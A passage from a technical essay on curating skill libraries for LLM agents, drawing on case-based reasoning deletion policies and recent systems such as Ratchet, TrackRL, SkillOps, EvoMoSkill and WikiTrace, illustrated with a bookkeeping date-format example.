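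*Work2Skill* (2026) tests transfer by running the skills instead. It takes 64 computer tasks and changes the names, settings or requirements in each. A flight booking, for example, gets a new destination, date and seat preference. Skills from the original tasks improved all four models' results on the changed versions. A similar test of the date rule would have to change the bank's or the ledger's date format, because new client names and amounts would leave the conditions that matter the same as in Leeds.

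## What case-based reasoning learned about keeping and deleting cases

Even if a harness tests new rules carefully, its library keeps growing, and someone eventually has to decide what to delete. Researchers studied this decision in the 1990s for case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one, much as judges apply precedents. A stored problem and its solution make up a case. *Case-Base Maintenance Beyond Case Deletion* (Schack, 2023) describes a four-phase cycle in which the program retrieves the most similar case, adapts its solution, tries out and corrects the result, and stores the new problem with the corrected solution.

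### When learning slows a program down

The utility problem that COMPOSER addressed, in which checking learned control rules takes longer than the search they save, also affected Prodigy, a planning program of the 1980s. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) described the trade-off in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*. In 1990, Minton proposed estimating each rule's utility and deleting the rule if the result was negative:

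utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − matching cost

Suppose checking a rule takes 0.1 seconds per problem, and the rule saves 5 seconds when it applies. If it applies to one problem in 20, its utility is 5 × 0.05 − 0.1 = +0.15 seconds per problem, so Prodigy should keep it. If it applies to one in 100, its utility is −0.05 seconds and Prodigy should delete it.

Case-based programs had a version of this called the swamping problem, in which the added time to search a large memory outweighs the benefit of the extra cases. Schack reports that better indexing and parallel computing have largely solved it for all but the largest memories. For agents with large skill libraries, the main difficulty is choosing the right skill, as in Song and Wei's experiment, rather than search time.

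### Cases that nothing can replace

Prodigy could still solve a problem after losing a control rule, though more slowly. A pure case-based program can solve problems only by using its cases, so deleting the wrong case can make some problems permanently unsolvable. Minton's formula doesn't account for this and tends to delete a rarely used case even if no other case can solve the same problems.

Smyth and Keane, in *Remembering To Forget* (1995), proposed a deletion policy that protects such cases. It relies on two sets, which Orduña Cabrera and Sànchez-Marrè, in *Case Base Maintenance*, define for a case c in a memory C:

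Coverage(c) = {c′ ∈ C : c can be adapted to solve c′}

Reachability(c) = {c′ ∈ C : c′ can be adapted to solve c}

Ideally, a case's coverage would include every future problem it could solve. Nobody can list those problems, so Smyth and Keane treat the stored cases as a sample of them.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent had six earlier imports in memory and could import a new file only by adapting one of them. Adaptation can work in only one direction, for example because the agent can leave out a step but not invent one.

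| Case | Coverage | Reachability | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C | A | Pivotal |
| B | B | A, B | Auxiliary |
| C | C, D | A, C | Spanning |
| D | D, E | C, D, E | Support |
| E | D, E | D, E | Support |
| F | F | F | Pivotal |

The four kinds differ in what the program would lose by deleting a case:

- **Pivotal:** No other case can solve this problem, so the program loses the ability to solve it.
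- **Auxiliary:** Another case solves this problem and everything else the case covers, so the program loses only speed.
- **Support:** Several cases have the same coverage, so the program can lose all but one of them.
- **Spanning:** The case links areas that other cases cover, so the program can lose it as long as those other cases remain.

Smyth and Keane delete auxiliary cases first, then support, spanning and pivotal cases. Here the agent deletes B first. Of the two support cases, it deletes D first, because more cases can solve D's problem than C's. It then deletes C, since A can solve C's problem and E can solve D's. The remaining cases, A, E and F, still solve all six problems. Any further deletion would leave at least one problem unsolved, and deleting F would do the least damage because F solves only one.

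The order of deletion changes if the agent uses Minton's formula and F is the case for a pension fund's annual import. The agent could delete F first, and would then be unable to import the fund's next file.

Smyth and Keane tested their policy on a program that valued houses. It started with 50 cases, could store up to 75, and learned from the 160 problems it received. Under their policy, the program could still solve all the problems. Its ability fell to 86% of the original level when it deleted cases at random and to 80% when it used Minton's formula.

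This was an easy test because the original 50 cases could already solve all 160 problems. A rule against deleting the original cases would also have scored 100%. A second experiment was harder because it varied the limit from 5 to 95 cases. Smyth and Keane calculated that the program needed at least 27 cases to solve everything. With a limit just above 25, it reached about 90% of full ability under their policy and about 60% under the other two.

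### Choosing which cases to add

A program can build a smaller memory from scratch instead of deleting cases from a full one. In 1999, Qiang Yang and a colleague named Zhu proposed doing this with a greedy method that repeatedly adds whichever case covers the most problems not yet covered. According to Orduña Cabrera and Sànchez-Marrè, the resulting memory always covers at least 63% as much as the best possible memory of the same size.

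The 63% comes from a short argument. Suppose the best K cases cover M problems. Whatever the greedy memory still lacks, those K cases could supply between them, so at least one of them would close 1/K of the gap. The greedy choice does at least as well. After K additions, the gap is therefore at most

M × (1 − 1/K)^K < M/e ≈ 0.37M

which leaves at least 63% covered. Suppose there is room for two cases. X covers problems 1, 2, 3 and 4, Y covers 1, 2 and 5, and Z covers 3, 4 and 6. The greedy method takes X first and can then add only one more problem, for a total of five. Y and Z together would have covered all six.

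### Counting how often each problem occurs

Two memories with the same size and coverage can perform very differently. *Remembering Why to Remember* (Leake and Wilson, 2000) illustrates this with problems on a line, where adapting a case takes more work the farther away the new problem is. In a simplified version, the line runs from 0 to 10, with case A at 7 and case B at 3. Either one, together with a third case at 10, covers the whole line. A can be adapted to slightly more problems than B, so a greedy method picks A. But if most problems occur near 2, adapting A to them takes more work, because they are about five units from A and only one from B.

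Leake and Wilson score a case by the work it saves. If a case solves a problem in 2 steps and the worst alternative takes 8, its score for that problem is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The program adds these scores across all the problems the case covers, and can give common problems more weight.

They tested the score on a program that planned routes within and between three cities. When requests were spread evenly, the program needed about 10% less adaptation work with the new score than with a method based on coverage, but it kept 39% more cases (284 against 204). The advantage was clearer when 95% of requests came from one or two busy cities and both methods kept the same number of cases, with the new score doing better in all but one comparison. However, the researchers told the program which cities would be busy, and in practice it would have to estimate this from past requests.

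In *Maintaining Case-Based Reasoners*, Wilson and Leake (2001) list the assumptions behind Smyth and Keane's policy, including that future problems will be evenly spread and that deleted cases cannot be recovered. If problems are concentrated in one area and the program can relearn the rest later, it may be sensible to give up some coverage for speed.

### Redundant cases and harmful ones

All these methods look for cases a program can do without, and assume that every stored solution is correct. They can even protect a case whose solution is wrong. Adapting the correct cases around it will not reproduce the wrong solution, so the program may label the case pivotal, as if no other case could solve that problem, and delete it last.

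Finding harmful cases requires a record of what happens when the program uses them. In 1991, Aha, Kibler and Albert compared three programs that label a new item by finding similar stored examples. IB1 stores every training example. IB2 saves space by storing only the examples it gets wrong, but it nearly always gets corrupted examples wrong, so it stores those too. In one run where each value had a 10% chance of random replacement, 20 of the 76 examples IB2 kept were corrupted. A harness that writes lessons mainly after failures has a similar weakness, because some failures are bad luck and it stores lessons from those too.

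IB3 also stores its mistakes, but puts each one on probation. It proceeds as follows:

1. When a training item arrives, IB3 checks which nearby stored examples would have labeled it correctly and updates their records. Examples on probation build up a record this way, usually without affecting the program's answers.
2. IB3 calculates a confidence interval for each example's accuracy and another for the base rate, the share of all training items that have the example's label.
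3. If the accuracy interval lies entirely above the base-rate interval, IB3 starts to trust the example. If it lies entirely below, IB3 deletes the example. If they overlap, IB3 waits.

The test requires 90% confidence to trust an example but only 75% confidence to delete one.

One task was to recognize digits on a display with seven lights, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. One stored example was right in 46% of its 53 trials, while only 12% of the 250 training items had the same digit. The 90% intervals are roughly 35% to 57% for its accuracy and 9% to 16% for the base rate. IB3 treated the example as reliable because the whole accuracy range is above the base-rate range. An example with 46% accuracy would deserve deletion if its label applied to 80% of items.

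The table shows accuracy on new items, with the share of training examples kept in parentheses. IB1 kept all of them.

| Data | IB1 | IB2 | IB3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in the US Congress | 91.8% | 90.9% (11.1%) | 91.6% (7.4%) |
| Tumor types | 34.7% | 32.9% (71.3%) | 38.6% (16.4%) |
| Faulty digit display | 70.5% | 62.4% (41.5%) | 71.7% (28.7%) |
| Noisy waveforms | 75.2% | 69.6% (32.5%) | 73.8% (14.6%) |
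| Heart disease, Cleveland | 75.7% | 71.4% (30.4%) | 78.0% (7.7%) |
| Heart disease, Hungary | 58.7% | 55.9% (36.0%) | 80.5% (7.5%) |

IB3 beat IB2 on all six sets while keeping fewer examples, and beat IB1 on four. But Aha and colleagues note that IB3 cannot distinguish a corrupted example from a correct example of a rare exception. If the bookkeeping agent had one client in Chicago and fifty like the one in Leeds, a correct record of leaving the Chicago dates alone would give the wrong answer for most similar files, so IB3 would probably delete it. IB3 also repeats its test after every training item, so a good example has many chances to fail by bad luck.

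When two cases disagree, a poor record doesn't show which one is wrong. Suppose the agent has three Chicago imports in memory. X and Y correctly record that the dates should be left alone, while W wrongly records that they should be swapped, because the software accepted the swapped file. W is the closest match for both X and Y, and X is the closest match for W. Older cleaning methods, such as Repeated Edited Nearest Neighbour, remove a case if its neighbors would give it the wrong label. With one neighbor per case, such a method would remove all three imports, including the two correct ones.

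Sarah Jane Delany and Pádraig Cunningham developed a method that instead removes cases that cause others to get the wrong label. *Blame-Based Noise Reduction* (Pasquier, Delany and Cunningham, 2005) presents it for this whole family of programs. W causes two errors, more than any other case, so the method considers it first. It removes W only if the cases that W helped to label correctly still get the right label without it. W helped with none, so the method removes it. X and Y are then each other's closest match, and both get the right label.

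This works because the program can identify which stored case produced each answer and already has the correct labels. An agent may have several skills open when a task fails, and may have ignored the one that looks responsible. To find the cause, someone would have to rerun the task, leaving out each suspect skill in turn.

### When correct experience becomes misleading

A case can also become harmful without any error in it, because the world has changed. Leake and Wilson (1999) argue that case-based reasoning depends on two regularities. Problem-solution regularity means that similar problems have similar solutions. Problem-distribution regularity means that new problems resemble the stored ones. Wilson (2001), in *Case-Base Maintenance*, turns each into a percentage:

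| | What it measures | If it falls, check whether |
|---|---|---|
| Problem-solution regularity | How often the case that looks most similar is nearly as useful as the best one in memory | The program overlooks a feature that matters, or old solutions no longer work |
| Problem-distribution regularity | How often a new problem has a sufficiently similar case in memory | The memory lacks cases, or the program is too limited in how it can adapt them |

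Suppose a route planner moves to a district with many one-way streets. It still finds similar past trips for most new ones, but the stored routes work less often because some of those trips run in the opposite direction. The planner needs to take direction into account when it compares trips, and adding more cases may not help. A closed road also makes stored routes work less often, but then the routes themselves need changing.

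The Chicago import is a failure of problem-solution regularity. The request closely resembled those from Leeds, but the comparison didn't include the date order, which determined the correct solution. A harness that monitored only similarity would not have detected the failure.

Measuring the first percentage is difficult because the program has to know which case would have been best. One program, ROBBIE, solved a problem first and then looked for the stored solution closest to the final one. If that solution came from a different case than the one it had retrieved, its measure of similarity needed improvement. This method can mislead when solutions are simple. Wilson gives the example of a program that estimates the price of carrots from last week's price and gets it wrong. A light bulb in its memory might cost exactly the right amount, but the program shouldn't conclude that carrots are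 like light bulbs.

Trends can show what kind of repair is needed. If a program's estimates of building costs are consistently too low, prices have probably risen. Deleting the old cases would throw away useful experience, and overwriting their prices would lose the history. Wilson suggests leaving the cases as they are and adding a rule that adjusts each price after retrieval. A program can also deactivate cases it isn't using and keep them in secondary storage, so the decision can be reversed.

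### What carries over to skill libraries

Minton's formula still has the right quantities for evaluating a skill, but the matching term now includes the space the skill's description takes up and the chance that the skill distracts the agent from a better one. Smyth and Keane's warning about rare cases also applies. If only one skill explains how to file a client's annual tax return, eleven months without use is no reason to delete it.

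An agent usually has more to fall back on than a pure case-based program, because its language model can attempt the task without any skill. Deleting a skill is therefore less dangerous than deleting a case, and in that respect a skill resembles one of Prodigy's control rules. But curated skills raised the average pass rate in SkillsBench, so some skills add abilities as well as speed. To find out whether a skill is pivotal, an engineer would have to run its tasks without it.

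Coverage is much harder to establish for skills than for cases. Smyth and Keane's program could work out which problems it could solve by adapting each case. A written skill's coverage depends on how a model reads it, varies from run to run and changes with a new model. Testing each of 100 skills five times on each of 100 tasks would take 50,000 runs. ASSAY needs far fewer runs, but its individual scores were too noisy to rely on.

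A coverage set also lists only the problems a case can solve, and omits those where it would do harm. This omission matters less when a program retrieves one case for one problem and checks the adapted solution before using it. It matters more for an agent's skills, because a skill can enter the prompt for a task its writer never had in mind and change how the agent does that task. If the date rule were the only one that worked for Leeds, York and Cardiff, it would count as pivotal and be among the last deleted, even if it caused errors in Chicago.

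Adding the damage to Minton's formula doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the rule saves 10 minutes on each of 40 British imports a month and causes 300 minutes of repairs to one American ledger. The total is 400 − 300 = +100 minutes, so the rule stays in place for everyone. Limiting it to the British clients would save all 400 minutes, but the formula only compares keeping the rule with deleting it.

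Schack studied deleting parts of cases instead of whole ones. This usually reduces problem-solving ability, as any compression does, but in limited circumstances it increased that ability by making what was left easier to adapt. The equivalent for a skill would be to remove one harmful step and keep the rest. An engineer would still need to test the shortened skill, because a later step may depend on the one removed.

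## How skill libraries retire rules and keep their evidence

An engineer who suspects a stored skill is harmful can start with the record of what happened when agents used it. If the record looks bad, the engineer can retire the skill, rewrite it, or keep it and give the agent a way to check where it came from.

### Library drift and the Ratchet method

In *Library Drift*, Zhang and colleagues define library drift as what happens when a skill library makes an agent do worse on a fixed range of tasks than it would with no skills. They expect this to happen gradually as the agent keeps adding unchecked skills, searches return more stale and near-duplicate ones, and the agent fails more often without any error message that points to a skill.

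Their remedy is a method called Ratchet. It logs the result each time the agent uses a skill, and gives every skill a contribution score:

contribution = (successes − failures) / trials

Ratchet retires a skill once it has at least 100 trials and a score of −0.10 or lower, which means 45 or fewer successes in 100. It also keeps at most 50 skills active, dropping the one with the lowest score when a new skill would exceed that limit. The agent can no longer find a retired skill, but the skill's text and record stay in the database, so an engineer can see why Ratchet retired it and reinstate it.

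In Ratchet, the model writes a skill only after at least three failures share a pattern, and it follows a guide that the researchers supplied. The guide requires each skill to list pitfalls from observed failures and name a concrete final check. It forbids vague advice and skills that cover several patterns.

The researchers tested Ratchet on 100 short programming tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 did not solve reliably. The agent learned from 60 of them, and the other 40 were used to measure its progress. The success rate on those 40 rose from 0.258 at the start to an average of 0.584 over the last 10 of 100 rounds. The table compares the standard version with eight variations, averaging three runs of each. The gain is the average of the last 10 rounds minus the average of the first 10.

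| Version | Gain | Active skills at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Ratchet | +0.328 | 50 |
| Agent never sees the skills | +0.002 | 42 |
| Agent always gets the top search result | +0.077 | 42 |
| No writing guide | +0.187 | 50 |
| Retirement after 20 trials, at a score of 0 or lower | −0.019 | 2 |
| No merging of similar failure patterns | +0.374 | 50 |
| New skills allowed for patterns already covered | +0.363 | 50 |
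| Limit of 100 skills | +0.317 | 100 |
| Writing guide revised every ten rounds | +0.372 | 50 |

The writing guide accounts for a large part of the gain. The agent also gained much less when it had to use the top search result than when a model could decline every skill. The two duplicate filters had no visible benefit.

None of the variations removed retirement or the limit on library size, so the experiment doesn't show that an unmanaged library would drift. Doubling the limit hardly changed the average gain, although individual runs then ranged from +0.172 to +0.440. The 40 test tasks were also not fully separate from learning, because the method restores an earlier library if the test score stays more than 0.10 below its best for five rounds, according to *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the paper.

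### Why early retirement removed the benefit

Suppose a skill raises the success rate on its tasks from 26% to 50%. Under the stricter setting, Ratchet retires the skill if it has 10 or fewer successes after 20 trials, which happens 59% of the time. Under the standard setting, Ratchet retires it if it has 45 or fewer successes after 100 trials, which happens 18% of the time. Ratchet repeats the check as results come in, so the chance that it eventually retires the skill is higher than these figures.

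The stricter setting left only two active skills, and the agent used a skill on 19% of test tasks instead of 73%. Losing good skills explains why the gain disappeared, but not why the agent ended slightly below its starting point, since an empty library would only have returned it there. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the surviving skills did harm. They may be right, since a bad skill can stay active until it has 20 trials, but the drop of 0.019 is less than one test task in 40. All three runs declined slightly, which is weak evidence of real harm.

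The variation also combined a shorter trial period with a higher required success rate for skills (above 50% instead of above 45%), so the result can't show how much damage the shorter trial period did by itself.

### What the contribution score measures

The score counts successes and failures when the agent uses a skill, and never compares them with what would have happened otherwise. It therefore mixes the skill's effect with the difficulty of the tasks. These invented skills have each completed 100 trials:

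| Success without the skill | Success with it | Actual effect | Score | Ratchet's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 26% | None | −0.48 | Retire |
| 26% | 44% | +18 points | −0.12 | Retire |
| 95% | 60% | −35 points | +0.20 | Keep |

The longer paper concedes that retirement "measures correlation, not causation". The score may still have worked as a rough filter in the programming experiment, because the 45% cutoff fell between the agent's starting and final success rates. The cutoff suits easier tasks less well. Zhang and colleagues also tested Ratchet on software repairs that the agent already completed 65% of the time, where a skill used on typical tasks would have to lower the success rate by 20 percentage points before Ratchet retired it.

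The success rate on those repairs reached 0.87 in the best of the first 20 rounds, but choosing the best round favors lucky results. In the programming experiment, even the agent that never saw its skills had a best round 0.09 above its starting score.

### Ratchet's guarantee

The longer paper gives a proof that Ratchet limits how far a library can drift:

average success rate ≥ baseline − (τ + ε) − C × δ

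The baseline is the success rate without skills. τ is the retirement threshold of 0.10, ε is the allowed error in a skill's score, C is the limit of 50 skills, and δ is the chance that one skill's error exceeds ε. The paper sets δ at 0.001 and calculates an ε of about 0.20 after 100 trials, so the agent's success rate should fall at most 0.10 + 0.20 + (50 × 0.001) = 0.35 below the baseline. Even if this limit were correct, it would rule nothing out in the programming experiment, where the baseline was 0.258 and the success rate couldn't fall by more than that.

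The calculation also contains an error. It uses the form of Hoeffding's inequality for results between 0 and 1, but Ratchet counts a success as +1 and a failure as −1. An error of 0.20 on that scale is an error of 0.10 in the success rate. The chance of overestimating a skill by that much after 100 trials can be as high as

e^(−2 × 100 × 0.1²) = e^(−2) ≈ 0.135

With 50 skills, C × δ is about 6.8, so at the standard settings the guarantee allows the success rate to fall by more than 1. No success rate can fall that far, so the guarantee gives no protection at any baseline. Restoring the paper's δ of 0.001 would take about 345 trials per skill.

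The proof has three other flaws that more trials would not fix. It defines a skill's contribution as the difference between success with and without the skill, and wrongly assumes that the score estimates this difference. It also averages each skill's contribution over all tasks, although the agent chooses when to use the skill. Finally, the guarantee covers only skills with at least 100 trials, but new skills are active before then.

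### Comparing attempts with and without a skill

*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that includes the missing comparison. Its system, TrackRL, trains the model's weights while building a skill library. In this kind of training, the model already attempts each task several times. On each attempt, TrackRL randomly shows or hides each retrieved skill, independently of the others. Like the masked trials in ASSAY, this separates a skill's effect from the difficulty of its tasks.

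For each task, TrackRL subtracts the success rate without a skill from the rate with it. It then averages these differences, giving more weight to tasks with more attempts and to recent results, because the model changes during training. It removes a skill as harmful only if

u + λ × SE(u) < 0

where u is the average difference, SE(u) is its standard error, and λ sets how much confidence the decision requires. One skill left the library when its estimate reached −0.11 and the upper limit fell below zero. Another stayed with an estimate of +0.07 after 310 comparisons.

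A low u can also mean that the model has learned to succeed without the skill. TrackRL therefore tracks how often the model succeeds when it is not given the skill, and retires a skill that has become unnecessary. If the model later loses the ability, the system can write the skill again.

In a test on household tasks, a small model trained with TrackRL succeeded 78.1% of the time. The rate was 61.7% when TrackRL showed or hid all the retrieved skills together, which prevented it from evaluating them separately, and 71.9% when it never removed skills.

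TrackRL lets the library exceed its size limit if the only alternative is to drop skills with too little evidence to judge. Once a skill has enough comparisons, it can be removed when space runs out if its estimated benefit is zero or below, with no allowance for error in the estimate. Most removals in the experiment happened this way, and some of those skills may have been slightly useful but received low estimates by chance.

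The system also permanently rejects new skills that closely resemble one it removed as harmful, which could block a corrected version. If it had removed "Swap day and month before import", it might reject the same rule with the missing condition added. A bookkeeping agent normally does each import once, so its owner would have to pay for the repeated attempts that TrackRL gets from training.

### Upkeep by fixed rules

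In *SkillOps*, Song, Pu and Zhao (2026) try to maintain a library without running such tests. They describe each skill by its preconditions, operation, output, known ways of failing, and a check on the result. A program then scores the skill on how often agents use it successfully, whether it has duplicates, whether its output fits the skills that depend on it, how often it fails, and whether it lacks a check.

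The program merges skills with identical text, copies missing files and checks from duplicates, and adds converters where one skill's output doesn't fit the next. It can process 2,000 skills in under a second. It retires a skill that rarely succeeds only if a duplicate exists, so, like Smyth and Keane's policy, it can protect harmful rules as well as irreplaceable ones. The program would keep the date rule, and could add a check on the rule's results only by copying one from a similar skill.

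Song and colleagues tested seven existing agents with a 200-skill library before and after maintenance. Success rates were 0 to 2.9 percentage points higher after maintenance. The agents planned household tasks but didn't carry them out, and a plan counted as a success only if it exactly matched an annotated one.

SkillOps also includes its own planner, which scored 79.5%, compared with 70.6% for the best competing planner. Part of this lead may come from differences in the information the planners received. In a separate comparison, they tied at 79.5% when both had the same details about each task. Without those details, SkillOps led by 77.3% to 70.8%. The paper's tables disagree on the competing planner's score with these details, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

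### Repairing a rule

Retirement also discards whatever was right in a rule. *EvoMoSkill* therefore tries to find out what went wrong before changing anything. A stronger model compares the agent's failed runs with successful demonstrations of the same tasks and chooses a response:

| What the runs show | What changes |
|---|---|
| Following an instruction contributed to the failure | The skill's text |
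| The skill omits a necessary action | The skill's text |
| The agent received a skill that doesn't suit the task | The skill's scope |
| Suitable actions failed, or the cause is unclear | Nothing until there is more evidence |

For the Chicago import, the right fix would be to change the scope and keep the wording that works in Leeds. When the text needs changing, EvoMoSkill limits the number of edits, then compares the old and new versions. Changes to an existing skill's scope get less scrutiny, since they take effect in the next training round without a separate test.

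After adding specialized skills to its library, EvoMoSkill reruns a fixed set of tasks and compares each skill's success rate with its rate at entry. It retires a skill after a sustained decline but keeps the text as a draft to revise later. Using the same tasks prevents a change in difficulty from being mistaken for a change in the skill. However, some decline is likely even if nothing has changed, because skills selected for high initial success rates tend to have benefited from luck (the winner's curse).

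Rewriting skills without feedback is riskier. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* found that models kept the points they would have written anyway and tended to lose those they would rarely write themselves. An unusual exception about one bank's date format could easily be lost.

### Letting the agent check the source

An agent can also question a rule while working if it can see where the rule came from. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from household tasks. Under a rule written by ExpeL, a task involving a lamp ends once the lamp is on and the object is beside it, even if the object is still on the table. An agent followed the rule with a vase, declared the task finished and failed, though it had solved the same task without memory. In one of the runs behind the rule, a pencil had been lying beside the lit lamp for several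 turns, but the task ended only when the agent picked it up.

Their system, WikiTrace, preserves this evidence in three linked layers:

1. A short lesson gives the advice, when it applies, which run it came from, and whether that run succeeded.
2. A summary explains why the run seems to have succeeded or failed.
3. The full trajectory records every action and observation.

The agent starts each task with all the lessons. Its instructions are to open a lesson's source if the lesson lacks a necessary detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and again whenever an action fails. It can then reject or correct the lesson for the current task, but the stored lesson doesn't change, so the next agent will see the same mistake.

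Lee and colleagues tested WikiTrace on eight sets of tasks, including household chores, science experiments, crafting, phone apps and customer service. They compared it with the same lessons without their sources. The regression rate is the share of tasks that the agent usually solved without memory but failed in the new run:

| | Average score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% (on a rerun) |
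| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons with sources | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The first regression rate is above zero because an agent sometimes fails a task it usually solves. Each task cost 1.17 times as much with sources as with lessons alone. A second model benefited less from sources, scoring 92.7 with them and 90.9 without them on three of the sets.

The researchers also had a language model examine failures on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. Across all the memory systems they tested, it traced 184 of 355 failures to a stored item the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 70 cases and sound but not applicable to the task in 41. Giving the agent access to sources as well as lessons cut the combined total of these two kinds of failure from 26 to 13.

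Some of WikiTrace's advantage may come from its instructions rather than from the evidence. The agent given only the lessons was not told to question them. WikiTrace did better even in runs where the agent never opened a source, and in those runs the agent reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. In the earlier puzzle experiments, telling a model to treat its memory as a tentative hint also raised accuracy.

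Opening a source changed the agent's plan in 43% of the runs where the agent opened one. WikiTrace's lead over lessons alone was largest, at 10.4 points, when the agent opened a source after running into a problem or doubting a lesson. The lead was 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong.

Nothing in the Chicago import would prompt the agent to open the lesson's source. The Leeds lesson comes from a successful run, appears complete, conflicts with no other lesson, and leads to an import that the software accepts. If the agent opened the source anyway, it could see that the Leeds bank and ledger used different date orders and that Chicago's do not. But if the Leeds rule were superstitious, checking the source would only make it look well supported, because the trajectory would be the same as if the rule were sound.

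WikiTrace also never deletes a lesson, and it puts all of them in the prompt. That was manageable with lessons from 38 to 54 training runs per benchmark, but a library that keeps growing will need some way to choose which lessons the agent sees. The agent can't check lessons that are left out.
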